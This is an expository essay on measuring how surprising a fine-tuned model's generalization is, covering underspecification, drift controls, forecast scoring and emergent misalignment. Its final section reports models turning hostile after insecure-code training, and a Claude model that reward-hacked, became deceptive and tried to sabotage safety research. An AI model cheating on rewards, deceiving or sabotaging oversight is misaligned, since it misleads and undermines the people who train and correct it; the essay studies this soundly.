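# What makes a generalization surprising, and surprising relative to which predictor

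## How fine-tuning changes a model beyond its training examples

Generalization is how a trained model behaves on inputs that its training examples did not cover. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, this includes most of what users see, because no training set contains every possible request. Developers can often predict this behavior, but some models trained on a narrow set of examples have changed their behavior broadly, and others have failed to draw conclusions that looked trivial. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that the research community has "repeatedly been surprised" by such results. A result is surprising only relative to a prediction, which can come from a human expert, a language model asked for a forecast, a smaller experiment or a simple rule. The same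 result can therefore surprise an expert even if a simple rule predicted it.

### Training and testing a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numerical parameters. In pretraining, developers first adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. The result is called a base model, and it tends to continue documents rather than answer questions. All later training is called post-training, and the International AI Safety Report (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvements to it.

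Supervised fine-tuning is one form of post-training. The developer collects prompts paired with answers to imitate, and each training step adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The datasets can be tiny. Hunter and colleagues used 50 example answers for each trait they wanted to strengthen. In reinforcement learning, the other main form, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

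Developers can also change a model's behaviour without updating its weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's messages. In in-context learning, the model follows examples given in the prompt; Hunter and colleagues used eight. Both effects end when the text is removed from the prompt. Fine-tuning alters the model for every later prompt, including prompts unrelated to the training examples.

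Researchers test a fine-tuned model on new examples of the same kind as its training data (in-distribution) and on other kinds of input (out-of-distribution). Out-of-distribution inputs vary in how much they differ from the training data. OpenAI, for instance, tested a model trained on beneficial traits with evaluations progressively further from its training data.

### Why the examples do not settle the behaviour

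Suppose every training prompt has a tag naming English as the reply language, and every training answer is in English. At least two policies (rules for turning prompts into answers) fit this data perfectly: "reply in the language of the tag" and "always reply in English". They differ only when a tag names another language, such as Spanish, and no training example has such a tag.

Researchers have run this experiment on a Qwen model that already followed the tag almost every time, using training answers from a second model that also followed it. After training only on English examples, the Qwen model replied in English even when the tag specified Spanish. After training only on Spanish examples, it still followed the tag. It also still followed a Spanish tag after training on a mixture of English, French and German tags. The mixture result is easy to explain, because "always reply in English"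 no longer fits the data. The Spanish-only result is harder to explain, because those data are just as ambiguous as the English-only data, yet the model generalized differently. The reason may be that Qwen's pretraining data contained more English than Spanish, but this explanation came after the result was known.

A model's starting weights can affect its predictions on new inputs even when the training data are the same. Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every training example has x₁ = x₂ and y = 2x₁. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit without error. On a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the prediction is w₁, which the training data don't determine. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, changes both weights equally here, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. Training from (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1), which gives a prediction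 of 1, while training from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), which gives a prediction of 2.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the general problem its name. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. They separate this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data actually favour a shortcut. Surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions are an example: a model that relies on the ink scores better in training, so every training run should show the same defect. Under underspecification, by contrast, runs that differ only in their random seed can behave differently in use. (The seed is a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the order of the examples.)

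In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about geometric relations among 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute an angle from four cities, either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on sets that mixed the two regions. The models had finished pretraining with nearly equal error, and the median model reached 89% accuracy on the in-distribution test, but accuracy on the mixed sets ranged from 7% to 50%. Models that never generalized fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that did.

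The deciding factor appears to be the internal map of the cities that each model formed in pretraining. When Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into a model, mixed-set accuracy rose from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. These are toy models in a world with known geometry, and the size of the spread may not carry over to large systems. But the design isolates the cause unusually well, because data, architecture and method were all constant. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, covers the same question for language models in general: when several policies achieve similar training error, which do models tend to learn by default?

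### The four parts of a claim about generalization

A usable claim about the effects of fine-tuning specifies the starting model, the training data, the test prompts and the outcome counted. "Training on insecure code makes models misaligned" is too vague to predict or test. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from claims that specify all four. One concerns whether training GPT-4.1 on 1,000 business-advice answers that flatter flawed plans would make it choose deceptive answers more often on a fixed set of 200 multiple-choice questions.

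Identifying the starting model requires specifying the pretraining snapshot as well as the model family. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned successive pretraining snapshots of the same model on the same insecure code. Some became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer. Each result was an average over four seeds, which makes chance in the fine-tuning a less likely explanation for the differences.

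The format of training data, as well as its topic, may affect what a model learns. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares training on conversations with training on documents. Training on liberal or conservative conversations changed how models handled a later task on gender bias. Training on documents of facts about subjects such as factory farming changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their behaviour on later tasks. The conversations and documents also differed in subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Models can also pick up accidental correlations in their training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe models that reject true facts when a question has a particular format, and trace this to such correlations.

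The choice of test prompts matters because effects usually weaken with distance from the training topic, as the political shifts in the conversation experiment did. Surface features shared by the training examples can also distort the results. If every example opens with the same system prompt, the model may show the new behaviour only when that prompt is present. Testing with the prompt will then overstate how general the change is, and testing without it may miss the change. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a forum post, argues that this problem affects published results on generalization.

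The same answers from a fine-tuned model can show a clear loss of safety or little change, depending on which outcome is measured. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) counted how often fine-tuned models fulfilled unsafe requests, and for hate-speech requests they also measured how toxic the replies were. With further training, a small Llama model fulfilled unsafe requests more often, but the average toxicity of its replies to hate-speech requests changed much less.

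### Turning answers into scores

A language model usually picks its answers at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. A single striking answer is therefore weak evidence, so researchers report rates. Chen and colleagues draw 20 answers to each of their 200 questions and measure the share that pick the misaligned option.

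Multiple-choice answers are easy to count, but they are a proxy for what a model does in open conversation. Free-form answers are now usually scored by another language model, known as a judge. In Hunter and colleagues' procedure, the judge first checks whether a reply contains any evidence about the trait, then rates the trait from 0 to 100. To check the ratings, they had a second model rescore 1,200 replies. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 overall, and between 0.69 and 0.95 for individual traits. The two models could still share a bias, and the comparison with human raters was limited to spot checks.

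Some tests read a model's probabilities directly instead of sampling its answers. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model produced the correct name and whether it gave that name a higher probability than a random one. The second measure can detect learning too weak to show in the model's answers.

### Drift and variation between runs

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with the content of the training examples. This is called drift, and it means that a change in score after fine-tuning is not necessarily an effect of that content. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on general-purpose instructions that contained no safety-related questions, and in every case the models fulfilled more unsafe requests afterwards. Someone who saw the same rise after training a model on tax advice could easily attribute it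 to the tax advice by mistake.

The remedy is a control run on neutral data. Write s(0) for the score before training, s(D) for the score after training on the data of interest, and s(C) for the score after training on the control data. The part of the change that belongs to the data of interest is

[s(D) − s(0)] − [s(C) − s(0)] = s(D) − s(C).

The starting score cancels out, so the informative comparison is with a model that had some other training, rather than with the untouched model.

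What counts as neutral is a judgement call, and it affects the answer. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in their datasets with answers from the model itself, most of the safety loss disappeared. Hunter and colleagues estimated drift both from training on data meant to elicit "nothing in particular" and from the average effect of training on all the other traits. For one Qwen model's tendency to claim sentience, the first method gave a shift of 0.15 on their standardized scale and the second gave 0.72. The second estimate may include whatever the trait datasets have in common, such as strongly worded answers. An effect might therefore remain after subtracting the smaller estimate but not after subtracting the larger one.

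Chance in the training run is a separate problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) built new datasets to improve a model's accuracy on Greek reasoning problems, then retrained one configuration, changing only the random seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and this 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. The language of reasoning was more stable, and the model always reasoned in Greek in all three runs. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though random sampling of answers probably contributed to that gap.

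Seed variation is a spread, so nobody can subtract it as a fixed amount. A difference has to be large compared with it. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, then detecting a true difference Δ with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes roughly

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

runs for each of the two conditions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put σ at 4.4 points, which gives about 11 runs per condition for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. An estimate of σ from three runs is itself rough, but the order of magnitude explains why so few experiments meet the standard. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning (2025)* notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Hunter and colleagues, with 240 combinations of trait, method and model to cover, ran each one once.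 Patterns that recur across their three models are fairly safe from this objection, whereas a single surprising number for one trait in one model is not.

Chen and colleagues use one rule to account for both drift and much of the noise. They count a failure mode as having emerged only if its rise passes two tests. First, the rise must be statistically significant across the 200 questions. This test is weak, since a shift of half a percentage point can pass. Second, the rise must exceed a threshold τ = μ + Kσ, where μ and σ are here the mean and standard deviation of the same model's shifts after six fine-tunings on harmless factual questions. They choose K for each model so that harmless training produces a false positive at most 5% of the time.

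### Four kinds of case

Four kinds of result have done the most to make researchers ask what makes a generalization surprising. A persona shift occurs when training on a narrow kind of example changes the character a model displays across unrelated tasks. The best-known form is emergent misalignment, in which the new character is broadly harmful. Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a model draws a conclusion from facts in its training data, none of which appear in the prompt. A reversal failure occurs when a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer with A when asked about B. Subliminal learning occurs when a trait passes from one model to another through training data with no visible connection to the trait.

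## How to measure surprise against a predictor

How surprising an outcome is depends on the predictor and the information it had. A researcher who knows only that a dataset consists of business advice may be surprised when a model trained on it becomes more deceptive, but might have expected this after reading the advice and seeing that it flatters bad plans. Measuring surprise therefore requires specifying the outcome to be predicted, the predictor and its information before training, and recording the forecast as a probability.

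Feelings of surprise are a poor substitute for that probability. *Making sense of surprise* describes an experiment by Teigen and Keren in which participants read about a runner, Erik. They put his chance of winning at 37.4% on average with one rival ahead of him and at 14.1% with several. Yet they rated a win as slightly more surprising with one rival (4.16 against 3.96 on a five-point scale).

### Scoring a forecast

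If a predictor gave probability q to what then happened, its surprisal is

S = −log₂ q.

Surprise can be measured in bits, where each extra bit means the predictor gave the outcome half as much probability. The main alternative is the squared error, (q − y)², where q is the probability the predictor gave to an event and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose we ask whether training on a certain dataset will make a model more deceptive. An expert gives this a probability of 0.02, a language model 0.25 and a simple rule 0.70. The table shows their scores for both possible answers.

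| Predictor | Probability | Surprisal if it happens (bits) | Squared error if it happens | Surprisal if it doesn't (bits) | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Language model | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Simple rule | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 1.74 | 0.49 |

Suppose the model does become more deceptive. The result is then very surprising relative to the expert and hardly surprising relative to the rule. The difference in surprisal between two predictors A and B puts a number on this:

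S(A) − S(B) = log₂(q(B) / q(A)).

For the expert and the rule it is 5.13 bits, because the rule gave the outcome 35 times as much probability.

Surprisal penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily than squared error does. If the expert had given 0.002 instead of 0.02, the squared error would barely rise, from 0.960 to 0.996, but the surprisal would rise by 3.3 bits. An event that was given a probability of zero has infinite surprisal if it happens, so anyone using this score needs a way to avoid zeros. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree" and scored each model's answers by their surprisal relative to the pooled answers of all the others. Parikh set the probability of each answer at (n + 1)/(N + V), where n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave,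 and V is the number of distinct answers in all. With 832 answers and 20 distinct words, for example, an answer that no other model gave scores 9.7 bits instead of infinity.

For a set of N forecasts, the Brier score is the mean squared error:

(1/N) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)².

A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, but that is often too easy a standard. In Chen and colleagues' test set, the failure emerged in about 22% of cases, so always answering 0.22 would score about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). A forecaster who scored 0.20 would beat the constant 0.5 but do worse than one who always gave the base rate. Plain accuracy has the same problem, since always answering "no" is right about 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on a resampled test set in which half the cases were positive.

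AUROC measures only the ranking of cases. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a random positive case a higher probability than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Dividing all of a forecaster's probabilities by ten would change its Brier score and surprisals but not its AUROC. AUROC also needs many cases, so it can't measure how surprising one result was.

### Randomness in the outcome and error in the forecast

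Because results vary from seed to seed, even a perfect forecaster will sometimes have given a low probability to what happened. Let p be the actual frequency of the outcome across runs that differ only in their seed, and q the forecast. The expected surprisal is then

p log₂(1/q) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − q)) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy, the expected surprisal of a predictor that knows p exactly:

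H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprisal that comes from forecasting q when the frequency is p:

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Only the divergence measures the predictor's error, because even a predictor with the right probability would have an expected surprisal equal to the entropy.

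Suppose the model in the example becomes more deceptive in a quarter of runs. The entropy is then 0.81 bits. The language model forecast 0.25, so it has no error, while the expert and the rule each have an error of 0.62 bits. The single run in which the outcome occurred made the rule look much better than the expert, but by this measure they were equally wrong. The squared error splits in the same way, into p(1 − p) and (q − p)². The second term is 0.05 for the expert and 0.20 for the rule, because squared error penalizes extreme forecasts less. Two reasonable scores can rank two poor predictors differently, though both rank the correct forecast first.

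We can't observe p from a single run. A partial remedy is to subtract the entropy of the predictor's forecast from its surprisal. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a paper on how language models recognise their own text, calls the difference excess surprise. It is 5.50 bits for the expert and −0.37 bits for the rule. Excess surprise measures how far the outcome's surprisal was above or below what the forecast implied, but it doesn't distinguish a bad forecast from bad luck.

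A training run is a computation, so its result is nearly determined once the seed and everything else are fixed. The frequency p therefore describes runs that the predictor couldn't tell apart. Surprise at a nearly determined result can still be reasonable. Baras and Na’aman point out in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that proved mathematical facts can be surprising even though standard probability theory gives them probability 1. One example is that 1/89 is the sum of the Fibonacci numbers, each shifted one decimal place further than the last.

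How much randomness remains depends on what the predictor has seen. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, work this out for forecasts of a numerical result R, such as a test score, by a predictor that may watch the start of training. Write I(c) for its information after an amount c of computation, and I(∞) for the record of the complete run. The expected squared error of the best possible predictor is

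E[Var(R | I(∞))] + E[Var(R | I(c)) − Var(R | I(∞))].

The first term is a minimum error that remains however much of the run the predictor sees. The second shrinks as the predictor sees more of the run, though under their assumptions no faster than a power of c. A real forecaster's error also includes the squared distance between its forecast and the best forecast possible from the same information, and only this part is due to the forecaster's mistake.

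Retraining helps to show whether a surprising result was a fluke. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Some didn't reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again. They also asked three language models to pick each dataset's effect from a list, and trained five other models on every dataset. The effect appeared in all five models for 84% of the datasets where the language models had picked correctly, but for only 53% of those where all three had missed. Some of the misses may therefore reflect quirks of the one small model used in the search, which no one could have predicted from reading the data.

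### Improbable and surprising

Every exact transcript is improbable. If each token of a 200-token reply had probability one half, the whole reply would have probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, gives the example of ten rolls of a die that looks fair. The sequences 1642346124 and 5555555555 have the same probability, about one in 60 million, and so the same surprisal of 25.8 bits, but only the second makes people suspect the die.

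To measure surprise, researchers need to group outcomes into classes before anyone sees the result. Chen and colleagues use a fixed rule to reduce 4,000 sampled answers to a single outcome, whether or not the failure emerged. Without such a rule, a researcher could always make the result look very surprising by describing it in enough detail.

The grouping also affects how well a predictor appears to do. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read datasets and pick which of eight behaviours each would produce. The original plan counted only the behaviour that the dataset was designed to produce as correct. Participants were right 21% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many datasets produced several of the eight behaviours, so they counted any of these as correct. The same answers were then right 63% of the time, against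 50% for guessing. They reported both figures, which is the best protection when a grouping has to change after the fact. A coarse grouping can also hide surprises. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes models whose average prediction error was predictable before training but whose specific capabilities were not.

To explain why a run of fives is more suspicious than other rare classes of sequence, we need a rival hypothesis, here a loaded die, as well as grouping. The philosopher Paul Horwich, in *Probability and Evidence* (2016, first published in 1982), begins by observing that people can be surprised by things they had no active beliefs about, such as the moon exploding. In his proposal, which Baras quotes, an event E that is improbable under the assumed circumstances C is surprising only if it also makes C substantially less probable, because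 some initially implausible alternative K would have made E highly probable.

Bayesian surprise turns this idea into a quantity. *Novelty or Surprise?* presents the definition by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, which compares an observer's beliefs before and after some data arrive. If P(M) is the prior probability of each hypothesis M and P(M | D) its probability after data D, the Bayesian surprise is

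Σ P(M | D) log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)].

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. Itti and Baldi named its unit the "wow", and one wow is the surprise when the probability of a single hypothesis doubles.

Suppose the expert who forecast 0.02 had reached that number from two hypotheses. With probability 0.98, this kind of training teaches only a narrow habit, and the outcome then has probability 0.01. With probability 0.02, it changes the model's general character, and the outcome then has probability 0.5. The overall forecast is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.02. When the outcome occurs, the probability of the second hypothesis rises to about 0.505, and the Bayesian surprise is

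0.505 × log₂(0.505/0.02) + 0.495 × log₂(0.495/0.98) ≈ 1.86 bits.

A colleague might also forecast 0.02 but give the outcome that probability under both hypotheses, treating it as an accident of the seed. The surprisal is almost the same, but the colleague's beliefs about training don't change, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* recounts Itti and Baldi's example of a television screen full of static. Each frame is a very improbable pattern of dots, but after the first moments the viewer learns nothing from further frames. The same would be true of gibberish sampled from a model at a very high temperature.

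David Harker, in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), argues that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprises. Baras illustrates the objection, which Schlesinger had also made, with a die that everyone is certain is fair. If it lands on five ten times in a row, no rival hypothesis is available and their confidence that it is fair doesn't change, but they would be at least as surprised as if they had not been certain. Baras replies that the objection confuses feeling surprised with having a reason to look for an explanation. The observers would feel surprised, but they should still attribute the run to chance.

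Baras has a different objection, which matters more for measurement. Someone can invent a rival hypothesis for any outcome, such as a magician who controls the die and happens to like the sequence 1642346124. Unless something limits the rivals, every improbable event passes the test. Horwich limits them to hypotheses with a non-negligible prior probability. Baras argues that the reason to seek an explanation then comes entirely from Bayes' theorem, and surprise adds no independent reason. This is a serious loss for philosophers who want surprise to be such a reason, but it is acceptable for measuring generalization, where the purpose is to record how far a result should move someone's beliefs. Researchers do have to record the rival hypotheses and their prior probabilities before training, because otherwise they could add a convenient hypothesis afterwards.

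A training result can undermine the usual expectation before anyone has a theory that predicts it. Baras gives figures for a similar case, in which an event with prior probability 0.001 lowers confidence in the assumed circumstances from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the event has a probability of only 0.005 if those circumstances don't hold.

### Novelty, harm and importance

A result is novel if nobody has reported it before. Most novel results are unsurprising. For example, a model trained on a recipe collection that no one has used before will probably write recipes in that collection's style. A well-known result can still surprise a predictor that has never encountered it.

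Harm is also separate from surprise. Training a model to write phishing emails produces a harmful model, as everyone would expect. The loss of safety that Fraser and colleagues measured after harmless fine-tuning is also harmful, but readers of their paper should now predict it. A surprising change can be as trivial as a preference for one animal over another.

Surprise and importance are only loosely related. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored more than two million papers by how improbable their abstracts were under language models trained before the papers appeared. The most improbable ones were over-represented among both the most celebrated papers and the most discounted. In the humanities, the least surprising work was the most celebrated and cited. Baras and Na'aman hold that an event merits surprise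 only if it is both unexpected and significant to the person concerned. A couple's lottery win is equally improbable for everyone, but on their view only friends, family and others with a stake in it have reason to be surprised. They may be right about the emotion, but in a measurement it is better to keep surprise and importance separate, so that a large surprisal isn't mistaken for evidence that a result matters.

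### The 1999 test of emergence

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated creatures and robots to study lifelike behaviour, faced a similar problem in the 1990s. They often called a behaviour "emergent" when it had merely caught them off guard. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three conditions:

- **Design:** a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language.
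- **Observation:** an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language.
- **Surprise:** the link between the design and the behaviour is "non-obvious" to this observer.

Because the observer must know the design, surprise from plain ignorance doesn't count. Ronald and colleagues apply the test to a simulated ant that moves over a grid of black and white squares. The ant turns left on black and right on white, and repaints each square it lands on. After thousands of moves, it starts to build a regular "highway" that extends forever. This behaviour passes the test because it isn't obvious even to someone who knows the rules. A robot with one program that seeks walls and another that avoids obstacles ends up following walls. Its behaviour fails the test because anyone who knows about the two programs can work it out. Simulated birds that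 flock by three steering rules passed when they first appeared in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues suggest that they no longer would, because the technique has become routine in computer graphics and observers are now used to it.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, later applied the test to neural networks. They classed a network's generalization as emergent because someone who knows every connection and weight still can't predict how the network will classify new patterns without running the computation. By that standard nearly everything a language model does is emergent, so the test can't pick out the unusual cases. Their distinction between "unsurprising surprise", which stays within known bounds, and "surprising surprise" is more helpful. In terms of probabilities, an unsurprising surprise is one of several outcomes over which the forecast spread its probability,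 while a surprising surprise is an outcome to which it gave almost none.

The test has no scale, and its inventors judged their own examples after seeing the behaviour, which invites hindsight bias. They recognized part of the problem, writing that researchers who define emergence as a departure from an observer's model would want to document their expectations beforehand. A probability forecast records those expectations and also provides a scale.

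### What the predictor may know

"Fully aware of the design" could mean several things when the design is a fine-tuning run. At minimum, the predictor has a description of the subject of the data, the model and the outcome of interest. A wrong forecast based on this description may show only that the description left out something important.

A predictor given sample rows can see the tone and quality of the answers but may miss a rare pattern. If 10 rows out of 1,000 contain the pattern that matters, a random sample of 100 rows includes none of them 35% of the time, and a sample of 10 rows misses them 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues showed their simpler forecasters 100 rows of each dataset. They also gave every forecaster a definition of the failure, ten of the test questions, a description of the model that included its failure rate before training, and the rule for what counted as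 emergence.

Giving a predictor the full dataset rules out an unlucky sample as the reason for a wrong prediction, but only if the predictor reads all of it. Participants in Ye and colleagues' study saw ten rows of each dataset and could open all 150, which they did in 35% of trials. Chen and colleagues gave one language model tools to search all 1,000 rows, and it typically sampled 100 to 200. When a predictor has read everything and still fails, the cause is probably how the trained model learned from the data, or chance, rather than something the predictor didn't see.

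A predictor may also have results from other models. One of Chen and colleagues' methods gave the forecaster a table of results from weaker models trained on the same data. Others gave it the base rate of the failure across earlier training runs. A result that surprises such a predictor suggests that the new model differs from its predecessors.

A predictor that chooses from a list of eight possible behaviours doesn't have to think of the right one itself, which may be the hardest part. Ye and colleagues therefore also used an open-ended version, in which a language model proposed four side effects and a second model scored how closely each matched the real one. The surprise score was one minus the best match score. This version is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know what to look for.

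For an ideal predictor, extra information can't hurt on average. If Y is the outcome, I the information so far and J something new, then

H(Y | I, J) ≤ H(Y | I).

Real predictors have no such guarantee, since irrelevant rows can make their predictions worse. They may also have information that nobody meant to give them, as when a language model's training data discussed the result.

### Is a relative measure merely subjective?

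The same result can score 5.64 bits for one predictor and 0.51 for another, but both scores are objective. Once the outcome, the predictor and the information are recorded, anyone can recompute the score and get the same answer. Parikh's scores depend entirely on which other models are in the comparison, so Parikh saved a fixed version of the pool with each release. Leaving out whole families of models barely changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.993).

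How much the choice of predictor matters has to be tested. Zhang and Evans found rank correlations of at least 0.93 between their language models' scores for the same papers. But for ordinary reading, *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes that surprisal estimates differ substantially between models, and that larger models don't necessarily predict human reading times better. Ye and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.21) between how many of their three language models missed an effect and how surprised human researchers said they were to learn of it. A language model's failure to predict a result is therefore only slight evidence that the result would surprise an expert, so studies need to measure the two separately.

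A predictor's surprise is also more informative when its expectations were reasonable. Baras and Na'aman describe someone who comes home, sees friends' bicycles lined up outside and is still astonished by the party. The astonishment is unjustified because the evidence was in plain view. For forecasts, the corresponding quantity is the divergence D(p‖q), which compares a forecast with the frequency that the same information could have supported. In *The argument from surprise*, Currie (2017) also looks for an account that doesn't rest on psychology alone. On that account, an investigation can be productively surprising when its results can conflict with expectations about a wide range of subjects. By this standard, a failed forecast about one dataset and one model matters less than one that follows from a general view of what fine-tuning does.

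The choice of predictor remains a judgement, and it can go out of date. Researchers can store a language model and rerun it later, but they have to record human forecasts before the forecasters hear the result. A stored model stays useful only as long as everyone keeps using it. Ye and colleagues point out that replacing the language models behind their surprise scores would require rescoring the whole collection.

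## Narrow training that shifts a model's whole persona

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user who seems to be a beginner asks for help with a program, and the assistant provides code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when asked about things unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazis, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful, deceptive or hostile to people.

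The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight open questions the researchers had selected, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish was excluded. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes the trained model as a mixture that sometimes shows the old helpful persona and otherwise shows various misaligned ones.

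### The controls

The researchers also trained GPT-4o on altered versions of the dataset. When they replaced the flawed code with secure code, the misalignment disappeared, so fine-tuning on code in general didn't cause it. When they kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it, for example for a computer security class, most of the misalignment disappeared too. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to produce the effect, which seems to depend on giving that code to someone who didn't ask for it and may not notice the flaw.

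Evans thinks this may be partly why the same dataset had much less effect on weaker models. To treat the code as bad behaviour, a model has to detect an unannounced flaw and recognise that the user didn't want it. Evans adds that nobody fully understands the differences between models.

### How large the effect is

The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. On a second set, which the researchers finalized before testing the model on it, GPT-4o's rate was about 6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the open model with the clearest effect, gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent.

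Other researchers later got much higher rates by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time and were almost always coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. But these datasets are also more similar to the test than code is, because both consist of people asking for advice or opinions in ordinary English. Moving from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is therefore a smaller generalization than moving there from code.

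Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how much the format of the training data matters. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, with the wrong medical rule inside a function, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing only the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tested. A forecast based only on the data's subject could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

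The effect also occurs outside supervised fine-tuning. Evans describes a study in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, in a way similar to how it trains its products. The model could get a high score on some of the tasks by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also became deceptive in unrelated situations, and it tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it as a coding agent.

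The widest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. On the eight usual questions, the models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00. Domingues and colleagues also used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

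shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of the behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards. By this measure insecure code increased discrimination by 0.18. The eight questions had missed this change entirely.

Susceptibility varied greatly between models and had no clear relation to size. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Ministral model also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its shift may reflect lost competence. The Qwen model may have shifted so little because of how Domingues and colleagues trained it. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of new ones, and much of this model's unusual architecture got no new weights. They also ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so small differences between models may be due to the random seed.

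### Misaligned or unfiltered

The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a less alarming reading, in which fine-tuning undid some of OpenAI's later training and moved the model back towards predicting ordinary human text, which includes plenty of nasty opinions. The replicated insecure-code model was chatty and informal. When a user introduced herself as a devout Muslim and asked about God, it answered as a Muslim. GPT-4o judged samples of answers and rated the insecure-code model's as far more likely to be written by a human than the original model's.

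One result from the original experiment gives this reading some support. Another control, a version of GPT-4o that complied with harmful requests, scored about 5% on the questions fixed in advance, almost the same as the insecure-code model. But the secure-code model counts against this reading, as the post acknowledges, because that model also lost coherence without becoming misaligned. The post also couldn't explain why training on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, has a similar effect. Evans replied that the post had compared the insecure-code model only with the original GPT-4o, when the important comparison was with the controls.

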